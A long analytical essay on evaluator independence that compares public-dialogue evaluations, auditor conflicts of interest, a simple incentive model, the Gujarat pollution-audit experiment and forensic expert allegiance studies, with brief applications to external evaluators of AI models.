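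The evaluators had an early start and a formal contract, which the GM Nation? team had lacked, and a seat on the steering group, but they still missed much of the evidence. The change in the project explains some of this, but not the delayed questionnaire. Watermeyer and colleagues recommend that Sciencewise review its contracts and ensure that project teams accept evaluation. A useful contract would probably have to specify the number of observers and the timing of questionnaires, among other details. It would also have to bind the firm running the project, since a promise from the sponsor does not oblige its contractors to cooperate.

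The Cardiff team also had to give feedback during the project, which Rowe and Horlick-Jones had deliberately avoided at GM Nation?. Such feedback helps little if the timetable leaves no time to use it, even when the evaluator is commissioned early. The team had until the end of the next day to comment on an outline of the literature review. Its comments on the full review, sent on 19 January 2011, came too late to affect the interview questions because the interviews had begun at the start of the month.

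Sciencewise published the team's review in November 2012, a year after the project's own report. The review criticised the workshop for unclear tasks, too little time and a lack of recordings, and said the project's facilitators sometimes dominated the small groups. The evaluators said they could not judge the quality of several stages, but they also concluded that the project seemed to have met its main objectives. That conclusion is fairly generous given how little of the evidence they had seen. They may have been tactful towards a client, or they may have found the final report convincing.

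The evaluation took more than twice the staff time budgeted. Academics may accept this because they want to publish research, but a small consultancy would probably have to do less work. Watermeyer and colleagues would prefer Sciencewise to fund fewer dialogues and evaluate them well. As evaluators, they stood to gain from bigger budgets, but their own overrun supports their argument.

### Evaluators who need the next contract

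A consultant who depends on government contracts has more to lose from a harsh report than a university lecturer does. For *Sustainable participation*, Chilvers (2010) studied the small field in which these consultants work, interviewing 21 practitioners, academics, policy makers and others by telephone in early 2009. Sciencewise commissioned the study, and six of the interviewees sat on its steering group.

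Chilvers found that some sponsors tended to return to experts they knew and trusted. Few practitioners worked as evaluators, and the main one his interviewees named was Warburton, who had been involved in most of the recent evaluations of government dialogues. Participedia, an online collection of participation cases, lists her firm, Shared Practice, as the independent evaluator of Sciencehorizons, a £306,000 dialogue about future technologies that ended in 2007. According to the *Sciencehorizons evaluation report*, the evaluation ran throughout the project. Such experience is valuable, and Chilvers's study contains no evidence that her evaluations were lenient. But when so few people do the work, a sponsor has little chance of getting a second opinion from someone who works differently.

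Chilvers asks whether depending on clients for income and future work leaves practitioners across the profession less room to criticise, but does not test this. The worry is reasonable for evaluators in particular, because some of the people who ran dialogues were also starting to evaluate them and could end up judging a firm they hoped to work with later.

Chilvers's interviewees spoke more about indifference. One consultant complained that clients wanted a report only because the rules required one, with the attitude that "we don't really care what it says". Chilvers warns that evaluation can easily become a rubber stamp. A funding condition like Sciencewise's can't solve this problem, because it can't make sponsors read the evaluations they have to buy. Another practitioner, though, said that outside scrutiny had made her think much more carefully about her work. Chilvers also says that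 almost all evaluators had to report soon after the dialogue finished, too early to see its longer-term effects.

These are impressions from a small group, and Chilvers did not check evaluators' reports against what had happened at the events. It is somewhat reassuring that Watermeyer and colleagues found plenty of criticism in ten evaluations of earlier Sciencewise dialogues. The evaluators of a dialogue on animals containing human material wrote that facilitators had reported a consensus when there was none. Evaluators of another, on energy, cited participants who felt under pressure to come up with an answer.

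Evaluators working within a government programme did publish unflattering findings. Most of the examples concern how events were run, where the blame falls on a contractor. Criticising the sponsor's motives may be harder. Watermeyer and colleagues were looking for practical lessons, so their selection cannot show whether evaluators avoided criticising those motives. They also had evaluation reports for only ten of the 17 dialogues in the project's literature review. A more fundamental limitation is that none of these dialogues had a second evaluator, hired by someone else, whose findings could be compared with those of the first.

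The terms of payment can add to the pressure. In May 2026 the National Co-ordinating Centre for Public Engagement (NCCPE), which supports universities' work with the public, invited bids to evaluate its own activities for £40,000. Under the brief, the centre pays half the fee on signing and half on completion "to the satisfaction of the steering and advisory group and the NCCPE" (NCCPE, 2026). The centre and its core funders nominate the group's members. A buyer needs some protection against poor work, but this wording could also let them withhold the second payment because they dislike the findings of a sound report. The centre could have tied that payment to an agreed list of tasks and let an outside expert settle disputes.

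### Citizens' assemblies

Independent evaluation was rare among citizens' assemblies and similar bodies whose members are chosen by lottery. In a 2020 OECD study, cited in the OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021), members' own feedback was the most common form of evaluation, at 67%. Academic analysis accounted for 17% and independent evaluation for 7%. Members know what helped them do their work, but most have never attended another assembly to compare theirs with.

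The OECD recommends independent evaluation for longer processes, such as those lasting four days or more. Smaller processes may rely on feedback from members and organisers if money is short. Independent evaluators should have no stake in the outcome and be independent of both the public authority and the organiser. The authority should choose them openly and appoint them early. For large processes, the OECD also suggests an oversight committee with outside members.

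Its advice on access is more specific than Sciencewise's principles. Evaluators should have recordings and controlled access to small-group discussions, and organisers should set aside time during the event for members to fill in questionnaires. The Cardiff team would probably have received more than five replies if such a rule had applied to their evaluation.

The OECD's advice on independence is less clear. It accepts in-house evaluators if they work separately from the people designing and running the process, but it is hard to see how an authority's own employee can also be at arm's length from the authority.

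The OECD suggests that an independent institution that receives government money should fund the evaluation, and gives two examples. Scottish Government Social Research funded the evaluation of the Scottish Citizens' Assembly. In Ireland, the prime minister's department provided the money for research evaluating the Citizens' Assembly, but the Irish Research Council ran the award process. The Irish arrangement better protects the evaluation's independence, because an evaluator hoping for more work would have to impress the research council, which has less reason than the department to want a flattering report.

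The table compares the three approaches.

| Approach | Who appoints | Who pays | When evaluation starts | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warburton and colleagues | Sponsor, which may use its own staff | Sponsor, as a cost of the exercise | First stage of planning | Sponsor, in the guide's main example |
| Sciencewise | Sponsor or programme, using an outside evaluator | Sponsor, programme or both | As early as possible | Programme, in the Cardiff case |
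| OECD | Authority or a separate body, through an open selection | Government, perhaps through an independent institution | Planning at the design stage | No fixed publisher, but the report should be accessible |

Participants have little power in any of these arrangements, but the OECD describes one way to give them more. Healthy Democracy, which runs such processes, has begun to let a small committee of members design their own evaluation. These members introduced daily feedback forms and wrote a long survey for their fellow members. The OECD suggests going further by recruiting members of the wider public as evaluators, perhaps by lottery, with training and expert support. Participants would then help set the criteria and judge the results, though somebody else would still have to pay for the training and give them access.

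## Incentive arguments for and against each commissioner

Some of the consultants who evaluate British public dialogues depend on government bodies for their next contract. The case reports do not show whether this softens their findings, but a simple calculation shows when an evaluator would gain from softening them and which changes to the arrangement should reduce that incentive.

### A model of the evaluator's choice

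Suppose an evaluator has found something the sponsor will not like. The evaluator can report it, or write a favourable report that they know to be false. Five quantities affect which choice pays better:

- V is the value to the evaluator of future work for the sponsor, or of future access.
- r_f is the chance of keeping that work or access after a favourable report.
- r_u is the chance of keeping it after an unfavourable report.
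- d is the chance that somebody detects a false report.
- P is the penalty for a detected false report, including fines, damages and business lost elsewhere.

The fee for the present job is the same either way, so it drops out. An honest evaluator can expect r_u × V, and a dishonest one r_f × V − d × P. Honesty therefore pays at least as well when

d × P ≥ (r_f − r_u) × V.

If V = £500,000, r_f = 0.9 and r_u = 0.5, an honest report costs the evaluator 0.4 × £500,000, or £200,000, in expected future work. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty for a dishonest report has to reach £4 million to offset that loss, eight times the value of the work at stake. Few small consultancies could pay that. If the most a firm can lose is £1 million, the chance of detection has to rise to 20% to offset the same loss.

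The figures are only illustrative, but they show which changes make the most difference.

| Situation | r_f | r_u | d | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor chooses the evaluator | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | £4 million |
| As above, but the report is only softened, which is hard to prove | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | £40 million |
| Sponsor is more tolerant of criticism | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | £1 million |
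| Back-checks catch half of all false reports | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | £400,000 |
| Somebody else assigns the evaluator | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 | None |

An evaluator caught cheating would probably lose the sponsor's work as well, but allowing for this lowers the penalty in the first row only to £3.55 million. The second row is more worrying, because an evaluator who wants to please a sponsor rarely needs to invent a result. Moving a serious problem from the summary to an appendix may be enough, and courts are unlikely to punish that.

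Financial auditing is a useful test of these assumptions because researchers have studied it for decades. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that organisations hire, pay and can fire their auditors, although the auditors are supposed to represent other people. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that a company is more likely to change its auditor after a critical report. So r_u seems to be lower than r_f, though this evidence does not show by how much.

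V can also be much larger than the audit fee. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, and many sold those services to the companies they audited. Some auditors offered a cheap first audit in the hope of more profitable work later. Individual auditors might also hope for a job with the client. A rule that deals only with the audit fee would leave these incentives in place.

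Reputation may work in the other direction. A £4 million penalty equals the loss of eight £500,000 contracts, and a large firm could easily lose that many clients in a scandal. An evaluator with two clients has much less to lose. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how American auditors treat their larger clients, offers some support for this. Among financially troubled companies, the larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. Auditors who mainly feared losing a big account should have been gentler with them. But the failure of a large company also attracts more lawsuits, so the auditors may have been protecting themselves against a larger P. Moore and colleagues consider the research on audit firm size inconclusive, and add that a partner's career can depend on a single client even if the firm's survival does not.

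### Assignment, access and critics

If a regulator assigns evaluators by lottery, what an evaluator reports doesn't affect its chance of more work. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, so no penalty is needed to offset the pressure. Researchers tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

This result depends on the assigning body not caring what the evaluator finds. A ministry that wants its technology industry to look safe may stop using harsh evaluators, and r_u then falls again because the evaluator depends on the ministry for work. Companies may also lobby the body that makes the assignments. Even under a lottery, an evaluator can still hope that the company will hire it later.

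Assigning evaluators independently doesn't make them work hard, either. Suppose thorough testing costs £20,000 more than a superficial check. If there is a 5% chance that anyone notices the difference, the penalty for skimping must be at least £400,000 to deter it. An independent commissioner therefore needs back-checks, or some other way to tell good work from bad. A sponsor has the same problem, but may mind less if the superficial check produces a favourable result.

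Some evaluators of AI models refuse payment from developers. This removes fees from V but leaves the value of access. Early access to an unreleased model can help a research group publish, recruit staff and attract donors. If the group values that access at £500,000 and the company is less likely to renew it after a bad report, the group faces the same calculation as a paid consultant. The nonprofits that discussed unpaid pilots with Anthropic would be in this position. Refusing money would make them more independent if they also had a right to access that the company could not withdraw.

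If a campaign group hires the evaluator, who then finds that the company has behaved well, a favourable report endangers future work. The chance of further work might be 0.5 after a favourable report (r_f) and 0.9 after an unfavourable one (r_u). The pressure is as strong as before but now favours an unfavourable report, so the same £4 million deterrent is needed to keep the evaluator from inventing a fault.

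False accusations are probably more likely to be detected, however, because the company has both the records and the motive to expose them, while outsiders may never notice false praise. If the company would expose half of all false accusations, a penalty of £400,000 is enough. But companies also dispute true accusations, often by citing confidential records, and readers may be unable to tell whether a denial is true.

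### Bias without dishonesty

In the model, the evaluator knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Moore and colleagues argue that such deliberate corruption is probably the exception among auditors, and that unconscious bias is far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and examine contrary evidence more critically, yet sincerely believe they have been fair.

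This process, which they call moral seduction, can happen gradually, without the auditor ever comparing d × P with the value of the account. In their example, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is on the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor would find it awkward to object after approving the earlier version. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation rather than admit to two years of mistakes, and by the fourth the auditor and client are covering up the violations together.

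The auditor's task can make this worse. People are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors normally assess accounts that the client has prepared. An evaluator who reviews a sponsor's safety report is in a similar position. The paper recommends that auditors make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's.

An experiment supports the claim that people believe their own biased judgements. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones. If they had only been trying to please someone, their private judgements should have been more accurate.

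Penalties cannot deter people from a bias they do not know they have. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman's testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, criticises the assumption that moral appeals and threats of sanctions can solve the problem. Even an auditor who sees the danger may give too little weight to a penalty. Annoying a client brings an immediate and nearly certain loss, while a lawsuit may come years later or not at all, and people facing that choice tend to risk the lawsuit.

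Disclosing the conflict of interest is a popular remedy that may backfire. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, describe earlier research in which disclosure gave advisers a moral licence to pursue their own interests because the audience had been warned. Readers also find it hard to know how much to discount a biased report, because knowing that the company paid for an evaluation, though useful, doesn't tell them what it would otherwise have concluded.

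The psychological evidence is stronger than the evidence about auditing. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors reduces the quality of audits. The accounting researcher Mark Nelson replied that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data first. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a profitable system. The industry may well have done so, but that does not show that Nelson was wrong about the need for more data.

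Checking is still useful. A back-check reveals a wrong measurement whether or not the error was intentional, and an evaluator who learns that their readings are always low can correct them. Large penalties may also lead a firm to have a second team review its work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had such a team, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron, the energy company whose collapse led to Andersen's own.

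Changing who assigns the evaluator may not be enough if bias comes from relationships, because an assigned evaluator who spends five years inside one company will make friends there. Moore and colleagues would appoint an audit firm for a fixed period, during which the client could not dismiss it, and then require a different firm. They would also ban auditors from taking jobs with the companies they audit and have a board committee choose the auditor instead of management. In terms of the model, the fixed period makes r_f equal to r_u while it lasts, and compulsory rotation means the auditor cannot hope for renewal at the end. Rotation also means that each new auditor has to learn the business from scratch, and Moore and colleagues concede that the research on whether it improves audits is mixed.

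Research suggests that people reason more self-critically when they must answer to an expert audience whose views they cannot guess. This favours a commissioner with mixed or unknown opinions, such as the steering board of GM Nation?, over a company's management or a campaign group.

### Usefulness against independence

An honest evaluation can still have no effect. Michael Quinn Patton, an American evaluation theorist, developed utilization-focused evaluation to address this problem. The evaluator first identifies the intended users of the findings, then involves them in choosing the questions and methods. Patton reasons that people are more likely to act on an evaluation if they understand it and it answers a question they wanted answered.

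This is a good argument for involving the sponsor, who usually has the power to change things. *Expanding Futuring Foresight Through Evaluative Thinking*, an article on Patton's website, contrasts such work with "summative" evaluation, which makes a final judgement on whether a programme works and should continue. According to the article, summative evaluators test effectiveness rigorously, but this testing tends to produce rigid models that may not suit a changed future.

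The sponsor isn't necessarily the right commissioner, because the intended user of the evaluation might be a regulator deciding whether to permit a product, or patients deciding whether to trust it. If the sponsor is the only intended user, it can steer the evaluator towards questions it already wants to answer. A company might sincerely want to know how to improve its safety training but not want to ask whether it should have released the product at all.

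Michael Scriven, a philosopher and a founder of evaluation as a discipline, put independence first. In *Evaluation Bias and its Control*, a reprint of a 1970s paper, Scriven (2010) treats bias as something evaluators have to control through how they organise their work. He also proposed goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator does not know the programme's stated goals, or disregards them, and looks for its actual effects, good or bad.

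Suppose a city opens a job-training centre with the goal of placing 500 people in work. A goal-based evaluator would count the placements, while a goal-free evaluator would ask what happened to the people who attended, and might find that many soon lost the jobs they found or that the centre's main benefit was its childcare. Youker, Zielinski and colleagues compared the two approaches in a case study. The people who used the evaluations said that the goal-free approach could widen the range of outcomes considered and help to develop or align goals. They also saw it as a supplement to goal-based evaluation.

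Goal-free evaluation weakens the sponsor's power over criteria. The evaluator can still follow Rowe and colleagues' advice to fix the criteria before an exercise begins, by announcing early which needs or effects will count without taking them from the sponsor's list. But somebody still has to decide which effects matter, and a sponsor who chooses and pays the evaluator can decline to hire them again.

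### Participants as evaluators

David Fetterman involved people much more than Patton did. In his empowerment evaluation, a programme's staff and participants evaluate it themselves, with a professional evaluator as a coach or "critical friend". In a common version, the group agrees on its mission, rates how well it carries out its main activities, and plans improvements that it can monitor. Fetterman launched the approach in 1993 as president of the American Evaluation Association. *Celebrating the 21st anniversary of empowerment evaluation with our critical friends* (2017) recalls that colleagues feared he was "giving evaluation away", and that he told them they were right.

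Two related approaches give participants less control. *Stakeholder Involvement Approaches to Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes collaborative evaluation, in which the evaluator stays in charge but consults people throughout, from participatory evaluation, in which the evaluator and participants share control. Such distinctions are useful for choosing a commissioner, because "we involved participants" may mean anything from asking their opinion to letting them write the conclusions. J. Bradley Cousins and colleagues, however, doubted that distinctions this sharp were worth the effort.

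Daniel Stufflebeam, another leading theorist, objected that the basic purpose of evaluation is to judge merit and worth, not to help people help themselves, however worthy that is. In a 1994 critique, excerpted in *The Debate*, a page on Fetterman's website, he called some popular approaches inadequate in philosophy, theory and practice. In a later textbook, Stufflebeam and Anthony Shinkfield classed empowerment evaluation among the "pseudo-evaluations". Mohaqeqmoein and Fetterman (2008) replied in *Neither too narrow nor too broad* that the textbook's definition was so restrictive that it excluded useful, high-quality work.

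The reliability of the results matters more than the argument over definitions. Scriven (2017), in *Empowerment evaluation 21 years later*, admired the approach for starting with the people who know most about how a programme operates and are well placed to carry out any recommendations. But he thought its validity and credibility were severely compromised because the evaluators are largely judging their own work, they are usually amateurs, and their coach is an enthusiast for the method. He suggested that they work with an outside team, or with a "critical enemy" as well as a critical friend.

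Fetterman and Abraham Wandersman say that people involved in a programme often judge it more harshly than outsiders do. In *Empowerment Evaluation* (2007), they report that many groups were highly critical of their own operations because they were tired of the same problems and wanted their programmes to succeed. They also say that internal and external evaluation can reinforce each other. In *Celebratory reflections, appreciations, clarifications, and comments* (2017), they add that someone with a stake in a programme may notice details that a less involved evaluator would miss.

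Both sides may be right about different situations. A teacher who wants a better timetable gains nothing by pretending the present one works. But if the teacher's job depends on a funder reading a good report, r_u is low and Scriven's suspicion is reasonable. Self-evaluation is therefore better suited to improving a programme than to showing outsiders that it deserves funding.

Fetterman and Wandersman support their reply mostly with their own experience. They call the evidence that empowerment occurs "incontrovertible", and cite a Native American wireless network and better test scores in poor rural schools. These are real achievements, but they don't show how much the evaluation contributed or whether the groups judged themselves accurately. Robin Miller and Rebecca Campbell also reviewed 46 published cases and found that 12 were empowerment evaluations in name only. Fetterman and Wandersman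 fairly object that those 12 should not have counted against the approach, but a funder who buys an "empowerment evaluation" should still check that it is one.

Critics have also said that empowerment evaluation gives more attention to staff than to the people a programme serves. Fetterman and Wandersman respond that participants are often a driving force, and that traditional evaluation has the same problem. The distinction between staff and participants matters for deciding who should commission evaluations, because staff who evaluate their own employer's programme are on the sponsor's side. If a software company's engineers rate their own safety work, that is a sponsor's evaluation, even if the engineers feel empowered by it.

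Participants can disagree with sponsors even when both are honest. Lee Sechrest, who reviewed Fetterman's first book on the subject, objected that the recipients of a programme might be satisfied with it while its sponsors saw no lasting benefit. Fetterman answered in *Response to Lee Sechrest's Book Review* that sponsors should take part too. That would make the disagreement explicit, but someone would then have to decide whose criteria prevail.

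### Predictions for each commissioner

**Sponsors** should be good at starting early, sharing inside information and acting on what they learn. If the incentive argument is right, the evaluators they choose should also report more favourable results than an independent second measurement would. The gap should be largest where the sponsor is an important repeat client and where the findings depend on judgement, since errors of judgement are hard to detect. If second measurements show no gap, reputation and professional standards are stronger than the argument implies.

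**Independent bodies** are likely to receive fewer falsely favourable reports, even if fees and penalties stay the same. But their evaluators will probably know less about the organisation they examine, and its managers may be slower to act on advice they did not ask for. Some of the work is also likely to be perfunctory unless the body checks it.

Reforms that change everything at once can show that the package works, but not why. A reform that makes biased reports more likely to be caught and raises the penalties, while the sponsor still hires the auditor, would help to separate deliberate from unconscious bias. Reports should become more accurate if auditors are mostly biasing them deliberately. If auditors mostly believe what they write, the threat of punishment should do little, though feedback from the back-checks may still help.

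**Participants** are likely to notice harms and benefits missing from the official list, and to be more willing to use findings they helped produce. They will usually have less technical skill and access. They are likely to judge a service harshly when they want it repaired and generously when a bad report could close it.

**Critics** who commission an evaluation will probably find faults that a sponsor would rather not look for. They will probably also make more false accusations than an independent body would, but fewer of these should go unanswered because the accused has a strong incentive to reply.

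## Experiments that changed who chose or paid the assessor

If the incentive argument is right, auditors will report more honestly when somebody other than the auditee assigns them and checks their work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. This is probably the best evidence on the question, because it comes from working auditors, real factories and pollution that anyone with the right equipment could measure. Psychologists have run smaller experiments that changed only which side an expert was working for.

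### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

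The system had safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the factory chose the next firm, so a reputation for leniency still helped a firm win work. Compulsory rotation does little to reduce this incentive if the client picks the replacement.

Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Factories in the ordinary system said they paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

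The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reforms had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random from the firms that had volunteered, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
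3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. These colleges could not audit the factories themselves, so they were not the auditors' competitors.
4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

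Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories in the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then measure false reporting in both groups as the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check reading of the same pollutant at the same outlet. Emissions vary from day to day, so any single pair of readings might differ, but that variation should not consistently favour the factory.

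In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 73% of factories emitted particulates, a harmful air pollutant, at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They placed only 7% above the limit. The back-checks found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. If factories had been controlling their emissions to stay just under the limit, the back-checks would have shown a similar cluster there, so the auditors must have been inventing numbers.

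The table gives the results for all pollutants together. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings of a pollutant normally vary.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Change under the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of audit readings within the legal limit, compared with back-checks | 29 percentage points | Down 23 points |
| Excess of audit readings just under the limit, compared with back-checks | 27 percentage points | Down 19 points |
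| Average audit reading minus back-check | −0.30 standard deviations | Up 0.21 |
| Average pollution in a final survey | 0.08 standard deviations above the back-check average | Down 0.21 |
| Readings within the limit in the final survey | 57% | Up 3 points, which could be chance |

The reforms removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but some auditors remained dishonest. Auditors under the reformed system still placed 39% of factories in the suspicious band for particulates, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

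Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reforms, so reporting in Gujarat could change without more honest auditors. The within-firm estimate for the gap between audits and back-checks is less certain because it rests on far fewer readings, and it could be due to chance.

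### From better reports to less pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers also surveyed emissions at the factories, including those that had never filed an audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. This difference depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary system. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

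Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This may be because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator's records show that it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors had found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

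Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They followed the system for only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

The reforms changed who chose and paid the auditor but left the factories with considerable power over the auditor's access. Factories in both groups knew when the auditor would visit, so they could run their filters properly that day. Around 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year, and the reforms made no clear difference to that share.

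### What the package can and cannot separate

Every factory in the reformed group received all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few factories to test the reforms separately, and they doubted that some of them would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, paying a fixed fee from a central pool would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. Back-checks would deter auditors less if leniency still attracted customers. An unsupervised auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work.

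These are sensible arguments, but they are not results of the experiment. For someone designing a cheaper reform, the most important unanswered question is whether back-checks and penalties would have been enough if the factories had kept the right to choose. The data contain some clues about the separate parts:

- **Pay for accuracy.** In the reformed group, reported pollution had been falling from season to season. It jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, relative to the trend and to the ordinary system. This suggests that the bonus mattered. But the researchers also allocated auditors afresh at the start of that year, and they had no random comparison group that went without the bonus.
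- **Back-checks.** Late in the experiment, firms that had recently had a back-check at an ordinary factory reported more accurately at other ordinary factories. They may have realised that somebody could check them there too. The researchers call this evidence tentative.
- **Higher income.** Greater wealth alone does not explain the improvement, because a firm working under both systems had the same bank balance in each. Fear of losing well-paid work may still have contributed.

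The experiment also provides little evidence about which independent body should assign assessors. Academics ran the lottery and raised the money, and unlike some ministries, they had no reason to protect the factories.

### Random assignment in Italian towns

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of assignment. Until 2011, mayors chose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. The national government then introduced random assignment as part of an austerity package. The other measures took effect immediately, but each town switched to a randomly assigned auditor only when its current auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so.

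*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the lottery broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they increased their capacity to raise taxes. The effects were larger where mayors had been most likely to capture their auditors, as one would expect from the incentive argument.

The effects were also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information, since an auditor chosen by the mayor may be partial but know the town, while an impartial stranger may miss things. Assigning auditors by lottery works best if everyone in the pool is competent.

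This is a natural experiment, so it relies on the assumption that towns whose auditors' terms ended earlier would otherwise have developed like the rest. It also measures the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the auditors' reports. The national government wanted larger surpluses, but residents who had to pay more tax may have seen the result differently, and they did not choose the auditor under either system.

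### Experts who thought they had a side

The Gujarat auditors were mostly inventing figures, and presumably knew it. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, looked for a bias that experts might not notice in themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by sex offenders. All scored the same case files, but the researchers randomly led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

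Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The experts received free training in two standard scoring tools and returned about three weeks later to score real but anonymised cases for $100 each. A retired lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes, posing as counsel for one side or the other. Only four of the 108 guessed that the legal case did not exist.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with effect sizes up to d = 0.85. Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.85 would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

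The bias was greater on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised than on the Static-99, which is more standardised and leaves less to the assessor's judgement. On the checklist, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The researchers then compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in less than 3% of pairs. The usual cutoff for considering an offender dangerous is 30, so a six-point gap could decide how a court sees an offender.

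The flat fee of $100 per file did not prevent this. Some experts may have hoped for more work, but they had no reason to think that a particular score would earn them more for this job. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of working for one side from the effect of hearing only that side's account, because the lawyer introduced both at once. An evaluator who has heard only the sponsor's account of a product might favor the sponsor even if a charity is paying.

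The result applies to participants and critics as much as to sponsors. A company that wants its model found safe is in the position of the defence, and a campaign group that wants it found dangerous is in the position of the prosecution. The experiment gives no reason to think that the group's evaluator would be more impartial than the company's. Because no experts in the experiment worked for a neutral court, it measures the gap between the two sides but doesn't show which was further from a fair score.

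Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that opposing experts in real trials also tend to disagree in their clients' favour, but lawyers may have hired people who already held views that favoured their side. In the experiment, the researchers assigned experts to sides at random, so selection could not explain the gap.

Selection can still add to the bias outside the laboratory. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in American jurisdictions with the death penalty. Of these, 140 would take capital cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would take none. Nobody refused only the defence, but 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, and not for the prosecution. These 18 were on average more strongly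 opposed to the death penalty.

Evaluators who distrust AI companies may likewise refuse to work for them and work mostly for the companies' critics instead. Choosing evaluators by lottery does not fix this if everyone who enters thinks alike, so whoever runs the lottery needs to check who volunteers.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

Later experiments have produced mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews two earlier projects in which people judged the reliability of witness statements after reading a letter from one side. One project produced an allegiance effect, but the other, *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023), which used the same materials with undergraduates, did not.

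Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own online experiment in Germany. They gave 159 people with some training in assessing witnesses a deliberately ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, although those working for the defence gave the lowest average ratings. However, when choosing the most important evidence, the defence's experts picked more points that undermined the allegation than the alleged victim's experts did.

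This is weak evidence against an allegiance effect, because the study fell short of the 206 participants the researchers had planned as a minimum, and reading a letter on a screen is a milder influence than meeting a lawyer in person. Still, it suggests that one can't assume the effect will be as large in other fields as it was in the American study.

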